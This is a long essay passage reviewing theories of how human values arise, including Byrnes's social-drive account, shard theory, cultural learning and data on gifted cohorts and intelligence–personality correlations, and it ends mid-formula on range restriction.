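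Byrnes bases his case that the desire for admiration is innate mostly on everyday observation. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he notes that children crave admiration very early, that people apparently want it in every culture, and that adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help them more. These observations are also compatible with learning, since adults' attention brings food and comfort to infants everywhere. Byrnes adds that people in the same culture differ greatly in how much they want admiration, whereas almost everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. But learning could also produce these differences, since seeking admiration has worked better for some people than for others.

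### How approval becomes pride

According to Byrnes, ideals can persist after praise stops because thoughts alone can trigger the circuit. Someone who realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased, even when alone. *Social drives 2* (2025) suggests that people habitually imagine how they would look to someone they admire, perhaps 10,000 times a day and often without noticing. Each time, they feel a faint version of the pleasure of real approval, and Byrnes identifies this faint pleasure with pride. The admired figure can be Jesus or a cartoon character. Byrnes reports that when someone important to him praises one of his posts, he wants to reread it, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

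Pride of this kind could keep devotion to a cause from slowly fading when each meeting leads only to another of equal value. If that value is 10 and every meeting also brings pride worth 1, then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the value stays at 10. In general, the value in such a loop settles at r/(1 − γ), which is ten times the reward when γ is 0.9, so a small, regular reward can sustain strong devotion.

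Byrnes now explains concern for distant strangers in a similar way. He had explained his refusal to trade a planet of aliens for a bubble tea by pointing to a predictor that doesn't learn when no people are present. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that he had overemphasized this explanation. A predictor that stops learning can produce a phobia, but compassion at a distance also requires a reward that responds to the belief that someone far away is suffering.

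Approval also affects which of their own desires people endorse. Suppose a man enjoys reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire outdoor types, he will tend to see the walk as what he really wants and the book as a bad habit. If they admire the well-read, he will regret the restlessness that keeps him from his book. Byrnes argues that when people think about themselves as having a desire, they partly picture themselves from outside, which brings to mind how others would react. He concludes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols. If Byrnes is right, people's urges and ideals both come from innate rewards, and the ideals come mainly from the reward for approval rather than from reason, as many people believe.

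### Two routes to a proud ideal

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* distinguishes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the person-first route, Bob's best friends or favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs. He finds it rewarding when his talk about wine pleases his friends, and later he can get some of that reward by imagining their reactions. On the desire-first route, Bob simply loves the taste of wine. Byrnes sees the two routes as ends of a spectrum.

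It is less obvious how a taste turns into pride, but Byrnes suggests two mechanisms, which could operate together. In the first, Bob's excitement about wine carries over to his feelings about anyone he sees enthusing about it, so he begins to admire them. He then feels proud of being someone they would approve of. In the second, Bob's delight in wine gets mixed up with his thoughts about other people, so he feels that sharing it must please them. Byrnes gives the example of an eight-year-old he knows who begs adults to watch him beat the boss in a video game, and who beams afterwards even when they have told him plainly that they don't care.

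Byrnes first attributed the boy's behaviour to a mistaken belief that other people share his tastes. A highly intelligent person would presumably correct that mistake and lose the pride that depended on it. Byrnes now leans towards explaining the behaviour by a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, though he is still quite uncertain about the details. Cross-talk doesn't require a false belief, so it could survive in someone very intelligent and well informed.

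### The mathematician who gives up money for truth

A hypothetical mathematician turns down a job at a bank, lives in a small flat and spends most weekends on number theory. Byrnes's account of his own devotion to truth suggests how she might have come to live like this.

A child innately dislikes being confused and delights in understanding. She comes to value puzzles because solving them ends her confusion. If she is unusually intelligent, she solves more of them than her classmates do, so she gets more reward from a drive no stronger than theirs, and mathematics comes to matter more to her than to them. Her intelligence has changed her values without weakening any innate drive.

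At twelve she reads about Emmy Noether, who lectured at Göttingen for years without a salary. Through the desire-first route, her excitement about mathematics spreads to Noether, whose imagined approval becomes rewarding. At university, the person-first route adds to this effect when a lecturer she admires praises one of her proofs and winces at a gap in the next. Approval Reward makes her proud of being rigorous.

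At twenty-six she refuses the bank's offer. She gives up the comfort and rest the salary would have bought, which are also innately rewarding, but refusing makes her proud at once. Byrnes makes the same point about people who save up for a car. Saving already feels good to them because they can tell their friends about the plan, or imagine telling them, so they aren't just accepting discomfort now for pleasure later.

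At forty, a mathematician finds an error in the theorem that made her famous, and she announces it even though some people will think less of her. Byrnes describes a similar attitude in himself. He hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right, but he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much care. He thinks this is because he takes pride in being honest and correct. If the mathematician has the same kind of pride, hiding the error would be worse for her than losing some admirers.

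Hume also wrote about the love of truth. He thought the pleasure of mathematics came mainly from exercising the mind, and he compared it to hunting. That could explain how she spent her weekends, but not why she announced the error.

She has stayed on track throughout by the standard of innate reward, though her genetic fitness is low if she has no children. This sort of story is easy to tell about anyone, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

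### Does the account explain too much?

Almost any conduct would please some real or imagined audience. A conformist wants to please his friends. People who think they are rejecting norms to be themselves are, in Byrnes's view, almost certainly following norms they picked up elsewhere, perhaps from film characters or from an ideal of authenticity. Someone who gives in secret can imagine an observer. Sympathy Reward is just as flexible, because a person can stop the unpleasant feeling of seeing a friend suffer either by helping or by looking away. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away, and he explains this partly by Approval Reward, since people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate. He also believes there are other social drives, including love, play, loneliness and a desire to be feared.

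Readers have raised cases that are awkward for the theory. A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that people feel more threatened when a close friend outperforms them at something they care about than when a stranger does, and that soldiers can feel compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered a similar question about "frenemies" by saying that a person can seem a friend when we attend to one thing about them and an enemy when we attend to another, and that we can switch quickly between the two. This may well be true, but unless researchers can tell whether someone sees a person as a friend or an enemy before they observe the reaction, the theory will fit any reaction.

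Another commenter, on *Social drives 2*, argued that approval can't explain how people first came to punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar shows others that you value honesty only if they have already seen people punish what they dislike. Byrnes agreed that his account needed another step and added one. If Beth insists on sushi when her sister Alice wants pizza, Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at what they think is bad, and can then show anger at liars to impress friends who value honesty. This explanation is reasonable, but Byrnes added it to meet an objection, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

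Byrnes infers that every innate social reaction must respond to what another person seems to feel, not directly to what they see or believe. The steering subsystem can react only to signals such as pleasure, pain and arousal. It has no concept of a saxophone, for example, so it can't react to the fact that Zoe is looking at one. An innate reaction to someone's beliefs, regardless of what that person seems to feel, would refute this part of the theory.

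People with weak social rewards provide a more practical test. Byrnes thinks that one common type of sociopath has unusually low arousal. If arousal multiplies the output of the circuit, these people should get weak rewards from both sympathy and approval but feel normal hunger. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he adds that they care very little about prestige, though a separate drive may make some of them seek dominance. It would be strong evidence against the theory if people whose arousal barely rises in response to others made sacrifices for ideals as often as everyone else. Researchers would need to measure arousal directly, for example from pupil size, rather than rely on a diagnosis of sociopathy, which is already partly based on callousness.

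*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival theory of why people follow norms, in which they have dedicated mental machinery for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing offenders. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that people inherit such machinery genetically, and Byrnes's explanation doesn't require it. He expects people to take their norms selectively from those they like and admire. For instance, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. If people adopted the rules of groups they didn't care about just as readily, dedicated machinery would be a better explanation than his.

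Recording the audience first would stop anyone from choosing it after the fact. Researchers could ask a large group of teenagers whom they admire and what they enjoy, and test how well the teenagers judge arguments. Ten years later, the researchers could see which ideals these people had made sacrifices for. On Byrnes's account, the teenagers' heroes and pleasures should predict their ideals well, and skill in judging arguments should add little to the prediction. The opposite result would give considerable support to the view that reasoning frees people from evolved drives.

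### Why Byrnes doubts that it is all about status

A simpler theory, which Byrnes associates with Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, among others, reduces ideals to the pursuit of prestige. As he describes it, people mostly act to maximise their future prestige and deceive themselves about doing so. He agrees that prestige is sometimes a very important motive but thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe. When he brings Zoe good news, the theory implies that he is looking forward to her higher opinion of him. He thinks her pleasure is rewarding in itself and her higher opinion is a side effect. He also considers a specific evolved instinct for self-deception implausible as neuroscience.

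*Social drives 2* calls this a minor dispute, because both theories predict roughly the same behaviour. The difference matters more for highly intelligent people. Someone clever enough to be certain of never being found out would still have a reason to stay honest in private if they took pride in honesty, but not if they wanted only prestige.

Byrnes doesn't know how long pride can last without real approval to support it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that people start behaving badly or erratically when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore, held great power for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. He is only one example, and not everyone would agree with that description. Byrnes believes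 that some pride can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

### What the view predicts

If ideals come from social drives, highly intelligent people should get their politics largely from those they admire and use their intelligence to defend it. The correlation between IQ and an ideology should then vary between countries and periods, depending on what educated people admire, and it should shrink when researchers compare people with similar friends and heroes. On Kanazawa's theory, by contrast, intelligent people should lean towards the same evolutionarily novel values everywhere. On Byrnes's account, brilliant fanatics can also have innate drives that work normally, since people find both the suffering of enemies and the approval of comrades rewarding.

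If this view is right, most ascetics should have admired another ascetic, in person or in a book, before they gave anything up. Renunciation without a community, a revered teacher or a God they believe is watching should be very rare at every level of intelligence. A monk who stops believing, or who loses respect for his order, should soon find the same plain food and hard bed much more difficult to bear.

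If ideals come from innate social drives, we would expect moral reformers who defy their society to have a smaller group that admires them, or at least to imagine someone who would approve. Byrnes's example is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. He says that most people who hear of it assume the donor really wants the salary and status, and that it has become more common, probably because a community now admires it. We would also expect a new moral argument to spread through networks of friends and admirers, and few people to make large sacrifices for it before someone they respect has accepted it.

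Byrnes's theory also predicts which people will accept unpopular moral conclusions. Sympathy Reward alone would favour slipping a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, because the person would feel better. Approval Reward discourages this, and in most people its effect is stronger. People with strong sympathy and little concern for approval should therefore be more willing than others to endorse such acts, whatever their IQ. Singer expects careful reasoning about ethics to widen people's concern for others. Byrnes can agree that this happens in people who enjoy understanding things and take pride in following an argument, but he would expect it much less often in equally intelligent people who don't.

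## The view that values come mainly from learning and culture

People who trace values mainly to learning and culture accept that innate rewards can make someone want admiration, but they deny that those rewards determine what the person comes to value. Someone who wants admiration has to learn what the people around them admire. A boy born in Sparta would have learned that it was courage in battle, and the same boy in a town of Talmudic scholars would have learned that it was knowledge of the law. In this view, the boy's upbringing and society matter more to his values than his intelligence does.

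### Values as learned concepts

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that most human values are concepts people learn along with their language. As a child listens to others, the cortex learns to predict what they will say and do, much as the model behind a chatbot learns to predict text. It also learns to place related concepts close together, so "honest" ends up near "trustworthy" and "good" and far from "cheat". At first the child only knows about honesty, and comes to care about it when reward becomes attached to it, partly through praise and punishment and partly because it lies near words such as "right" that already feel positive.

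Liking can spread between neighbouring concepts in the same way. Suppose a student cares about wildlife and has no opinion on rent control. If everyone she hears defending wildlife also defends rent control, the two ideas move closer together in her mind, and she may warm to rent control before hearing an argument for it. Millidge thinks this is how logically unrelated opinions cluster into ideologies, and why repetition works as propaganda. He considers this a normal result of how brains generalise, so high intelligence offers no obvious protection against it.

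Millidge describes these values as only loosely coupled to innate drives. A starving person plans mostly around food, but most adults in rich countries are fed, warm and safe, so he thinks they receive little innate reward to guide them. Instead, they look to the roles and ideals of their culture to decide what they should do. He also suggests that the cortex can influence the brain's reward signals, so that people can train themselves towards an ideal they learned from others. He thinks more intelligent people probably rely more on explicit reasoning, which sometimes leads them into trouble that simple habits would have avoided. But they reason with concepts from their culture, so a brilliant medieval monk and a brilliant animal welfare campaigner might reason equally well and still reach different conclusions.

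As an example of the cortex overriding an innate reaction, Millidge said that people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one. Byrnes suspects that the innate snake detector, like the one for spiders, responds to movement, so a photograph would not trigger a reaction for the cortex to override. He also doubted that words matter much, since people can value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other. Millidge answered that he meant abstract concepts in general.

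Their disagreement about well-fed people matters more. Byrnes thinks impressing one's friends is just as basic a reward as eating when hungry. Millidge agreed that social status is innately rewarding, but doubted that it directly explains almost everything people do. If Byrnes is right, well-fed people receive innate rewards in most conversations, and much less of their behavior needs a cultural explanation than Millidge supposed.

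### Shard theory and the refused drug

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed another account of how experience builds values, which they call shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile brings a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, in this case when there is a chance to see friends. In shard theory, a person's values consist of many shards, which grew out of different rewards and can conflict.

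The theory implies that people can learn from reward without wanting reward itself. Turner describes someone going out for pizza with friends after work. Before the first bite, they think about their friends, the way to the shop and the slice on the plate, so the reward from eating strengthens those thoughts. It would strengthen a desire for reward only if they had been thinking about reward.

Turner uses this to explain why people refuse drugs that would give them intense reward. If a learner tried every action often enough, the prediction-error rule would eventually teach it to value cocaine, and even to value buying a plane ticket to a place where cocaine is sold. But people don't try every action. A woman who loves her daughter and her work can foresee that cocaine would make her care less about both, so she refuses it. Her current values therefore keep her from getting the reward that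 would have changed them.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because she would also refuse if she merely expected addiction to make her miserable in the long run. A better test would be an offer of safe, lifelong stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Many people say they would decline it, but hardly anyone has had to make the choice. Turner himself thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they really needed the food. He also limits his argument to simple algorithms that learn which actions to repeat. He expects similar conclusions for learners that plan ahead, as people do for important decisions, but he has not shown this.

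The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes a puzzle behind the dispute. Whatever acts as reward in people should be simple enough for innate signals to supply, but it should also be what people are trying to achieve. Pope and Turner accept that the reward signal is simple but deny that people generally aim at it.

If foresight protects values, intelligence should make them more stable, because a better reasoner can see earlier where a step will lead. The values an intelligent person happens to have formed by twenty would then matter a great deal. Charlton, however, predicted that very intelligent people would change their ideas often.

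Turner also describes how such protection can fail. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. She would never convert just to please him, but she agrees to go to church because it is respectful, it might be interesting, and she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. She enjoys it and eventually converts. Judged by her earlier values, this is value drift. One reader objected that if Alice's wish to please Rick could guide her towards conversion, her atheism should have made her notice, since both draw on the same knowledge of the world. Another suggested that she could have converted without any hidden plan, because each small step was acceptable in itself. Greater intelligence might help Alice foresee the conversion, or it might only help her think of better reasons to go to church.

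An argument can also conflict with an older value. Suppose a man who has always thought stealing wrong becomes interested in utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He can keep his objection to stealing by rejecting the theory, applying it only to questions such as which charity to support, or adopting a version that includes a rule against theft. We would therefore expect moral arguments to change people most on subjects where they don't already have strong values.

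ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on human learning and found that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but that it leaves out top-down influences on what people value. For example, someone who reads one article about factory farming may start to see every restaurant menu differently, without having had a bad experience in any restaurant.

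### Copying what nobody understands

People take many of their values from others without testing them against their own rewards. Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist, has studied why. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he argues that human brilliance comes less from individual intelligence than from sharing information across communities and generations.

His example is manioc, a root crop that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. An article from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, describes how people in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then leave them to stand for two days. They do it because their parents did. Few have seen a case of poisoning, because nobody skips the steps. Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* adds that badly processed manioc can taste fine and that the harm, which includes paralysis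 of the legs, appears only gradually. An intelligent cook who dropped every step that didn't affect the taste would save hours of work but slowly poison her family.

Henrich calls such practices causally opaque, meaning that an individual can't easily work out what each step is for. He thinks the same is true of many values. For instance, most people in Western countries accept monogamous marriage, but few can explain what it is good for. Henrich (2008) argues that between birth and age twenty, culture builds much of the adult mind, including people's ideas of fairness and their willingness to cooperate.

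If the most useful customs are hard to understand, people who copy them faithfully will do better than people who keep only what they can justify. High intelligence could then be a handicap for anyone who trusted it too much. This resembles Charlton's complaint about "clever sillies", except that they would be overriding tradition rather than instinct. But harmful customs can be just as hard to understand. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites research in Fiji, where food taboos cut women's risk of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30%, and evidence from elsewhere that taboos on foods such as milk, eggs and fruit leave mothers and babies undernourished. A woman who used her reason to reject a taboo on eggs would probably have healthier children, so she would be on track by the standard of genetic fitness as well as by her own.

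Culture can even seem to reverse an innate dislike. Chili peppers contain capsaicin, which activates a pain channel and deters mammals from eating them. Yet about a quarter of the world's adults eat them regularly, according to a passage from Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* quoted in Robin Hanson's *How Plastic Are Values?*. Peter Turchin, in *How Social Norms Are Like Chili Peppers*, writes that children in countries such as Mexico learn to reinterpret the pain as pleasure, though he allows that their brains may be "rewired" only in a metaphorical sense. They may have learned that the burning comes with good food and good company. In that case, ordinary reward learning would have produced the taste, and culture would have provided the meals and company.

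### Prediction or admiration?

Byrnes agrees that people absorb a great deal from their culture, but he and Millidge disagree about how. In an exchange about Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Millidge argued that people learn much of their morality by building a predictive model of the culture around them. They extend that morality by deliberate reasoning and eventually come to feel the conclusions as well as believe them. His example was utilitarian concern for everyone's suffering, which he said hardly anyone felt before the eighteenth century but some people now feel deeply. He added that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer without objecting, which suggests that innate compassion does little on its own.

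Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they do so selectively, favoring people they regard as high-status. He also pointed out that every movement appeals to something people find innately motivating, such as compassion, spite or curiosity, and that nobody campaigns for an arbitrary goal such as trees having an even number of leaves.

The example of the leaves is a good argument that innate drives limit which ideals can catch on, but the drives still leave a wide choice. Compassion and xenophobia both have innate appeal, and Byrnes concedes that the drives may not determine which values people end up with. Romans presumably had much the same innate drives as the British of the 1780s, but only the British had a mass movement against the slave trade. To explain the difference, we need to know what people in each society were reading, hearing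 and arguing about.

Byrnes has the better case on the narrower question of how people acquire culture. A girl with Scottish parents who grows up in London hears their accent from birth and can predict it well, but she will probably speak like her friends. Prediction explains why she knows both accents, but not why she adopts only one. In *Heritability*, Byrnes argues that children choose whom to admire, often without realising it, and tend to lose admiration for their parents as they grow up. He also notes that most American women stopped breastfeeding within one generation in the mid-twentieth century, after countless generations had done it. People who passively absorbed their upbringing would not have changed so fast.

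Henrich's research fits this answer too. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* describes a study of Fijian villages in which Henrich and James Broesch found that people preferred to learn from those they saw as successful or knowledgeable, sometimes even on subjects unrelated to that success. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust among Tanzanian Maasai* explains why natural selection could favour this habit. Judging everyone's skill by watching them is slow and error-prone, so it is easier to copy people whom others already defer to. If that tendency is innate, culture reaches people partly through their social drives. People probably acquire concepts through prediction, and admiration strongly influences which ones they come to care about.

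### What comparisons between countries can show

If values come mainly from culture, equally intelligent people from different cultures should differ more in their values than people of different intelligence from the same culture. Suppose that country accounts for 10% of the variation in some value and IQ for 4%, and that the two are independent. Measured in units of the total variance, the average squared difference between two people picked at random is 2. It is 2 × 0.96 = 1.92 for two people with the same IQ and 2 × 0.90 = 1.80 for two people from the same country. The prediction therefore holds whenever country accounts for more of the variation than IQ does, even if most of the variation comes from something else, as in this example.

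Researchers could check this view by giving the same reasoning test and the same questions about values to people in many countries. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills comes fairly close, since it tests literacy and numeracy in more than thirty countries and includes questions about trust and volunteering.

Adoption studies provide only limited evidence about how culture shapes values. They usually find that growing up in the same home does little to make adults' personalities alike, which seems to count against theories that stress upbringing. But Byrnes explains in *Heritability* that these studies mostly compare families within one country and social class, so they can't detect the influence of anything those families share. He also cites research in which upbringing strongly affected people's political party and religious affiliation, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall.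 This is some evidence against a strong version of the culture view, because overall ideology seems closer to a person's values than party affiliation does.

The best-known cross-national experiment supports the culture view. In 2001, Henrich and colleagues reported on games played in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. One player offered another a share of a sum of money, and if the second player rejected the offer, neither got anything. The average offer ranged from 26% to 58% across societies. People offered more in societies that traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation, while personal characteristics such as age, sex and wealth explained little. The researchers did not measure intelligence, so they could not compare its effect with that of culture.

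Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011) analysed surveys from dozens of countries and found more agreement than disagreement about which values matter most. Only the answers about conformity followed the pattern they would expect if culture determined values, with agreement within countries and disagreement between them. Perhaps people everywhere value fairness but learn different ideas of what counts as a fair offer.

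Large differences between countries would count against Kanazawa's theory but not against Byrnes's, since people admire different things in different places. Comparing children who immigrate at about the same age could better distinguish Byrnes's theory from Millidge's. If exposure is what matters, children who hear the same amount of the local language and opinions should adopt local values to the same degree. Byrnes would expect the children who admire their new classmates to change much more than those who don't.

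## Whether highly intelligent people want different things

If innate drives lose influence as reasoning improves, highly intelligent people should care less than others about partners, children, friends, status and comfort. Kanazawa and Charlton expect something like this. Byrnes expects the drives to work as well in highly intelligent people as in anyone else. If values come mainly from culture, highly intelligent people should mostly want what their neighbours want. Values count as on track here if they match what innate circuitry rewards, although the number of children people have also bears on genetic fitness.

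### Gifted children at fifty

Ordinary school tests are little use for finding exceptional children, because many bright thirteen-year-olds get nearly everything right. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, and it used the SAT instead, an American college entrance exam for students about four years older. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study covers more than 5,000 people in five groups. Four groups are people identified through talent searches at about age twelve, and the fifth is graduate students from leading American science departments.

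*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) described 1,650 members of the two oldest groups. As children they had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, which would correspond to an IQ of about 135 or more if the exam had measured general intelligence. Researchers surveyed them at about fifty, with a response rate of 72%. In 2017 and 2018, researchers surveyed two more groups at the same age: 334 people who at twelve had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on either the mathematical or the verbal part of the exam, and 525 of the former science students.

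In one question, the researchers asked participants what made their lives worth living, then noted who mentioned family and who mentioned work. The table gives the percentage of men first, then of women. The marriage figures cover only participants who reported their income.

| | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 200 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Science students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 82 / 75 | 81 / 74 | 81 / 76 | 85 / 81 |
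| Family makes life worth living | 60 / 69 | 60 / 66 | 68 / 75 | 65 / 74 |
| Work makes life worth living | 12 / 14 | 20 / 18 | 18 / 25 | 21 / 23 |

The most able group was as likely to be married as the least able group, and mentioned family slightly more often. It also mentioned work more often, but apparently did not sacrifice family for it.

This comparison could have detected a fairly strong decline in the wish for a partner as ability rises. Suppose the wish had a correlation of −0.2 with ability. People in the top 1 in 100 are on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and people in the top 1 in 10,000 about 4.0, so the wish would be about 0.26 standard deviations weaker in the more able group (0.2 × 1.3). If people marry when the wish is above some threshold, and 82% of the less able men married, only about 74% of the more able men would have married. In fact 81% of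 241 men did, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large from the predicted 74%. The test is somewhat less sensitive than this calculation suggests, because a single childhood exam exaggerates the difference in ability between the groups, and marriage also depends on finding someone willing. The comparison could easily have missed a slight decline.

Answers about pride are less reassuring. In the most able group, 67% of men and 49% of women named family as what they were proudest of, compared with about 80% or more in the two oldest groups. The researchers probably counted answers differently in the two surveys, since the earlier percentages for family and work add up to at least 120 and the later ones to less than 100. The science students are a fairer comparison because they took part in the same survey as the most able group, and 78% of the men and 69% of the women among them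 named family. The most able group still named family less often, but it included only 71 women, and their answers about what makes life worth living show no similar gap.

Few participants seem to have given up on status or comfort. In the 2014 report, the median income was about $140,000 for men and $80,000 for women, roughly three times the figures for Americans their age. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and the participants together held 681 patents. Their high pay partly reflects what employers will offer for ability, so it doesn't prove that they strongly wanted money. But most could have afforded to live much more simply and work much less.

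They also spent much of their time on things other than work. Men in the most able group had spent about 48 hours a week on their careers and 34 on family and household over the previous fifteen years. Women had spent about 44 and 41 hours, respectively.

In the two oldest groups, men had worked 11 more hours a week than women. On average, men gave more weight to a high income and making an impact, while women gave more weight to close relationships, community and part-time work. If offered their ideal job, 30% of women and 7% of men would have worked less than 40 hours a week. Men and women valued improving the human condition about equally and were equally satisfied with their lives.

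Similar average differences exist in the general population. They also appeared among the former science students, even though the men and women in that group had very similar abilities and interests at twenty-five. Researchers disagree about how much of these differences is innate and how much people learn from their culture, but exceptional reasoning ability had not removed them in this group.

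The most able group did less well by the standard of genetic fitness. Three quarters of the men and two thirds of the women had biological children, with an average of 1.63 for men and 1.38 for women, well below the roughly 2.1 per woman needed to keep a population stable. The science students averaged 1.64 and 1.53. So people can say that family makes their lives worth living, spend more than thirty hours a week on it, and still have too few children to replace themselves.

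### The missing comparison with average people

The study did not follow a group of average ability in the same way, so we can't tell from these answers whether very able people care about family more or less than others do. The 60% figure would be low if 90% of average fifty-year-olds would have mentioned family, but high if only 40% would have. Comparisons within the top 1% also can't rule out a decline that happens entirely below an IQ of 135.

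The survey did include a standard questionnaire on life satisfaction, and the two oldest groups scored higher than 94% of the published norms, probably in large part because of their money and education. Gifted young people seem to be about as satisfied as their peers. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* reports a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which the two groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations. Results for happiness vary much more. *Are gifted adolescents more satisfied with their lives than their non-gifted peers?* cites one study in which happiness had a correlation of 0.44 with intelligence and another in which the correlation was 0.07. Satisfaction is also only an indirect sign of what people want, since someone who has lost interest in company may still be content.

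The study may also have missed some of the people most relevant to this question. A child usually enters a talent search because a parent or teacher suggests it, so gifted children who had fallen out with every adult around them probably never sat the exam. Members who later joined a monastery or cut off all contact would have been harder to reach and less likely to reply.

The missing replies could change the result only so much. If 80% of those who answered were married and nobody who failed to answer was, a 72% response rate would still mean that about 58% of the whole group was married, so most of them couldn't have been living in isolation.

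The researchers also gave each participant a choice between a $20 gift card and a donation to help poorer gifted children attend summer courses. About two thirds of people in the two oldest groups chose the donation. Unlike most of the survey, this measured what people did rather than what they reported, but $20 is a very small sacrifice on an income of $140,000.

### Personality across the range of ability

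Personality research can compare highly intelligent people with average people, though it measures general tendencies rather than particular desires. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) pooled correlations between dozens of traits and many kinds of mental test. The correlations come from the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*, which covers research from 1925 to 2013. Stanek and Ones adjusted them for measurement error, which makes them somewhat larger than the observed correlations.

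Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students, supplied about 354,500 of the 357,600 people in the analysis of compassion, so the researchers repeated their calculations in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023). The last column below gives results for inductive reasoning, the ability to find the rule behind a pattern. Tests of inductive reasoning depend less on schooling and vocabulary, so they probably come closer to measuring the ability that is supposed to free people from their drives.

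| Trait | General ability, all samples | General ability, without Project Talent | Inductive reasoning, without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Sociability | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Warmth | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Dominance | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Ambition | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

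The result for compassion depends almost entirely on whether one trusts Project Talent. On the full data, a person with an IQ of 145 would be about 0.8 standard deviations more compassionate than average. Without Project Talent the difference disappears, but that estimate comes from only 3,021 people, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.06. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, the book that presents these results, Stanek and Ones interpret compassion as a way of building up goodwill that later helps the person who showed it. That may be right, but the finding comes mostly from one survey. Project Talent had the great advantage of being representative, but it relied on teenagers' descriptions of themselves, and brighter teenagers may have known better which answers sounded kind.

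Neither estimate suggests that general ability reduces compassion, and warmth and ambition hardly vary with general ability either. The best evidence here for the opposite view is that people who are better at inductive reasoning are slightly less sociable, a finding from about 129,000 people. People three standard deviations above average in inductive reasoning would, on average, be about a third of a standard deviation below the mean in sociability, though about 37% of them would still be above it.

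Kanazawa would expect intelligent people to be drawn to new things in general. The correlation between intelligence and openness supports him less than it first appears to, because openness combines several traits. Interest in ideas has a correlation of 0.40 with general ability, but seeking variety has a correlation of only 0.04 and interest in art and beauty 0.06. Intelligent people apparently like thinking, but are hardly more attracted than others to novelty as such. Byrnes's account would predict this if people who understand things easily get more reward from curiosity. Another of the traits, a preference for non-traditional ways, fits Kanazawa's view better, with a correlation of 0.19 with ability.

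For openness, at least, the correlation with intelligence found in ordinary people seems to hold just above an IQ of 130. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of 0.21 before adjusting for measurement error. People with IQs of at least 130 average about 2.4 standard deviations higher in IQ than everyone else, so if the relationship is linear, they should average about 0.5 standard deviations higher in openness. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites a meta-analysis that compared gifted people with others and found a gap of 0.47. Nobody has made a comparable check at 145 or 160.

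### Students, narrow ranges and self-description

Stanek and Ones found a correlation of −0.01 between general ability and agreeableness, the broad trait that includes compassion and politeness, in 375 samples with about 330,000 people. Some single studies, however, find that more intelligent people are less agreeable. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, gave nine mental tests and a personality questionnaire to 299 Spanish university students and found a correlation of −0.24, which is too large to be due to sampling chance.

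University admission could explain part of the difference. Suppose a university admits people who are either very able or pleasant and cooperative enough to have done well at school. Among the students it accepts, the less able will tend to be more agreeable, even if the two traits are unrelated in the whole population. Personality research relies heavily on students, and *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* lists such non-random samples among the field's standing problems.

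Samples with a narrow range of ability also make real correlations look smaller. If the correlation in the whole population is ρ, and a sample has only a fraction u of the usual spread in ability, the sample will show roughly

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

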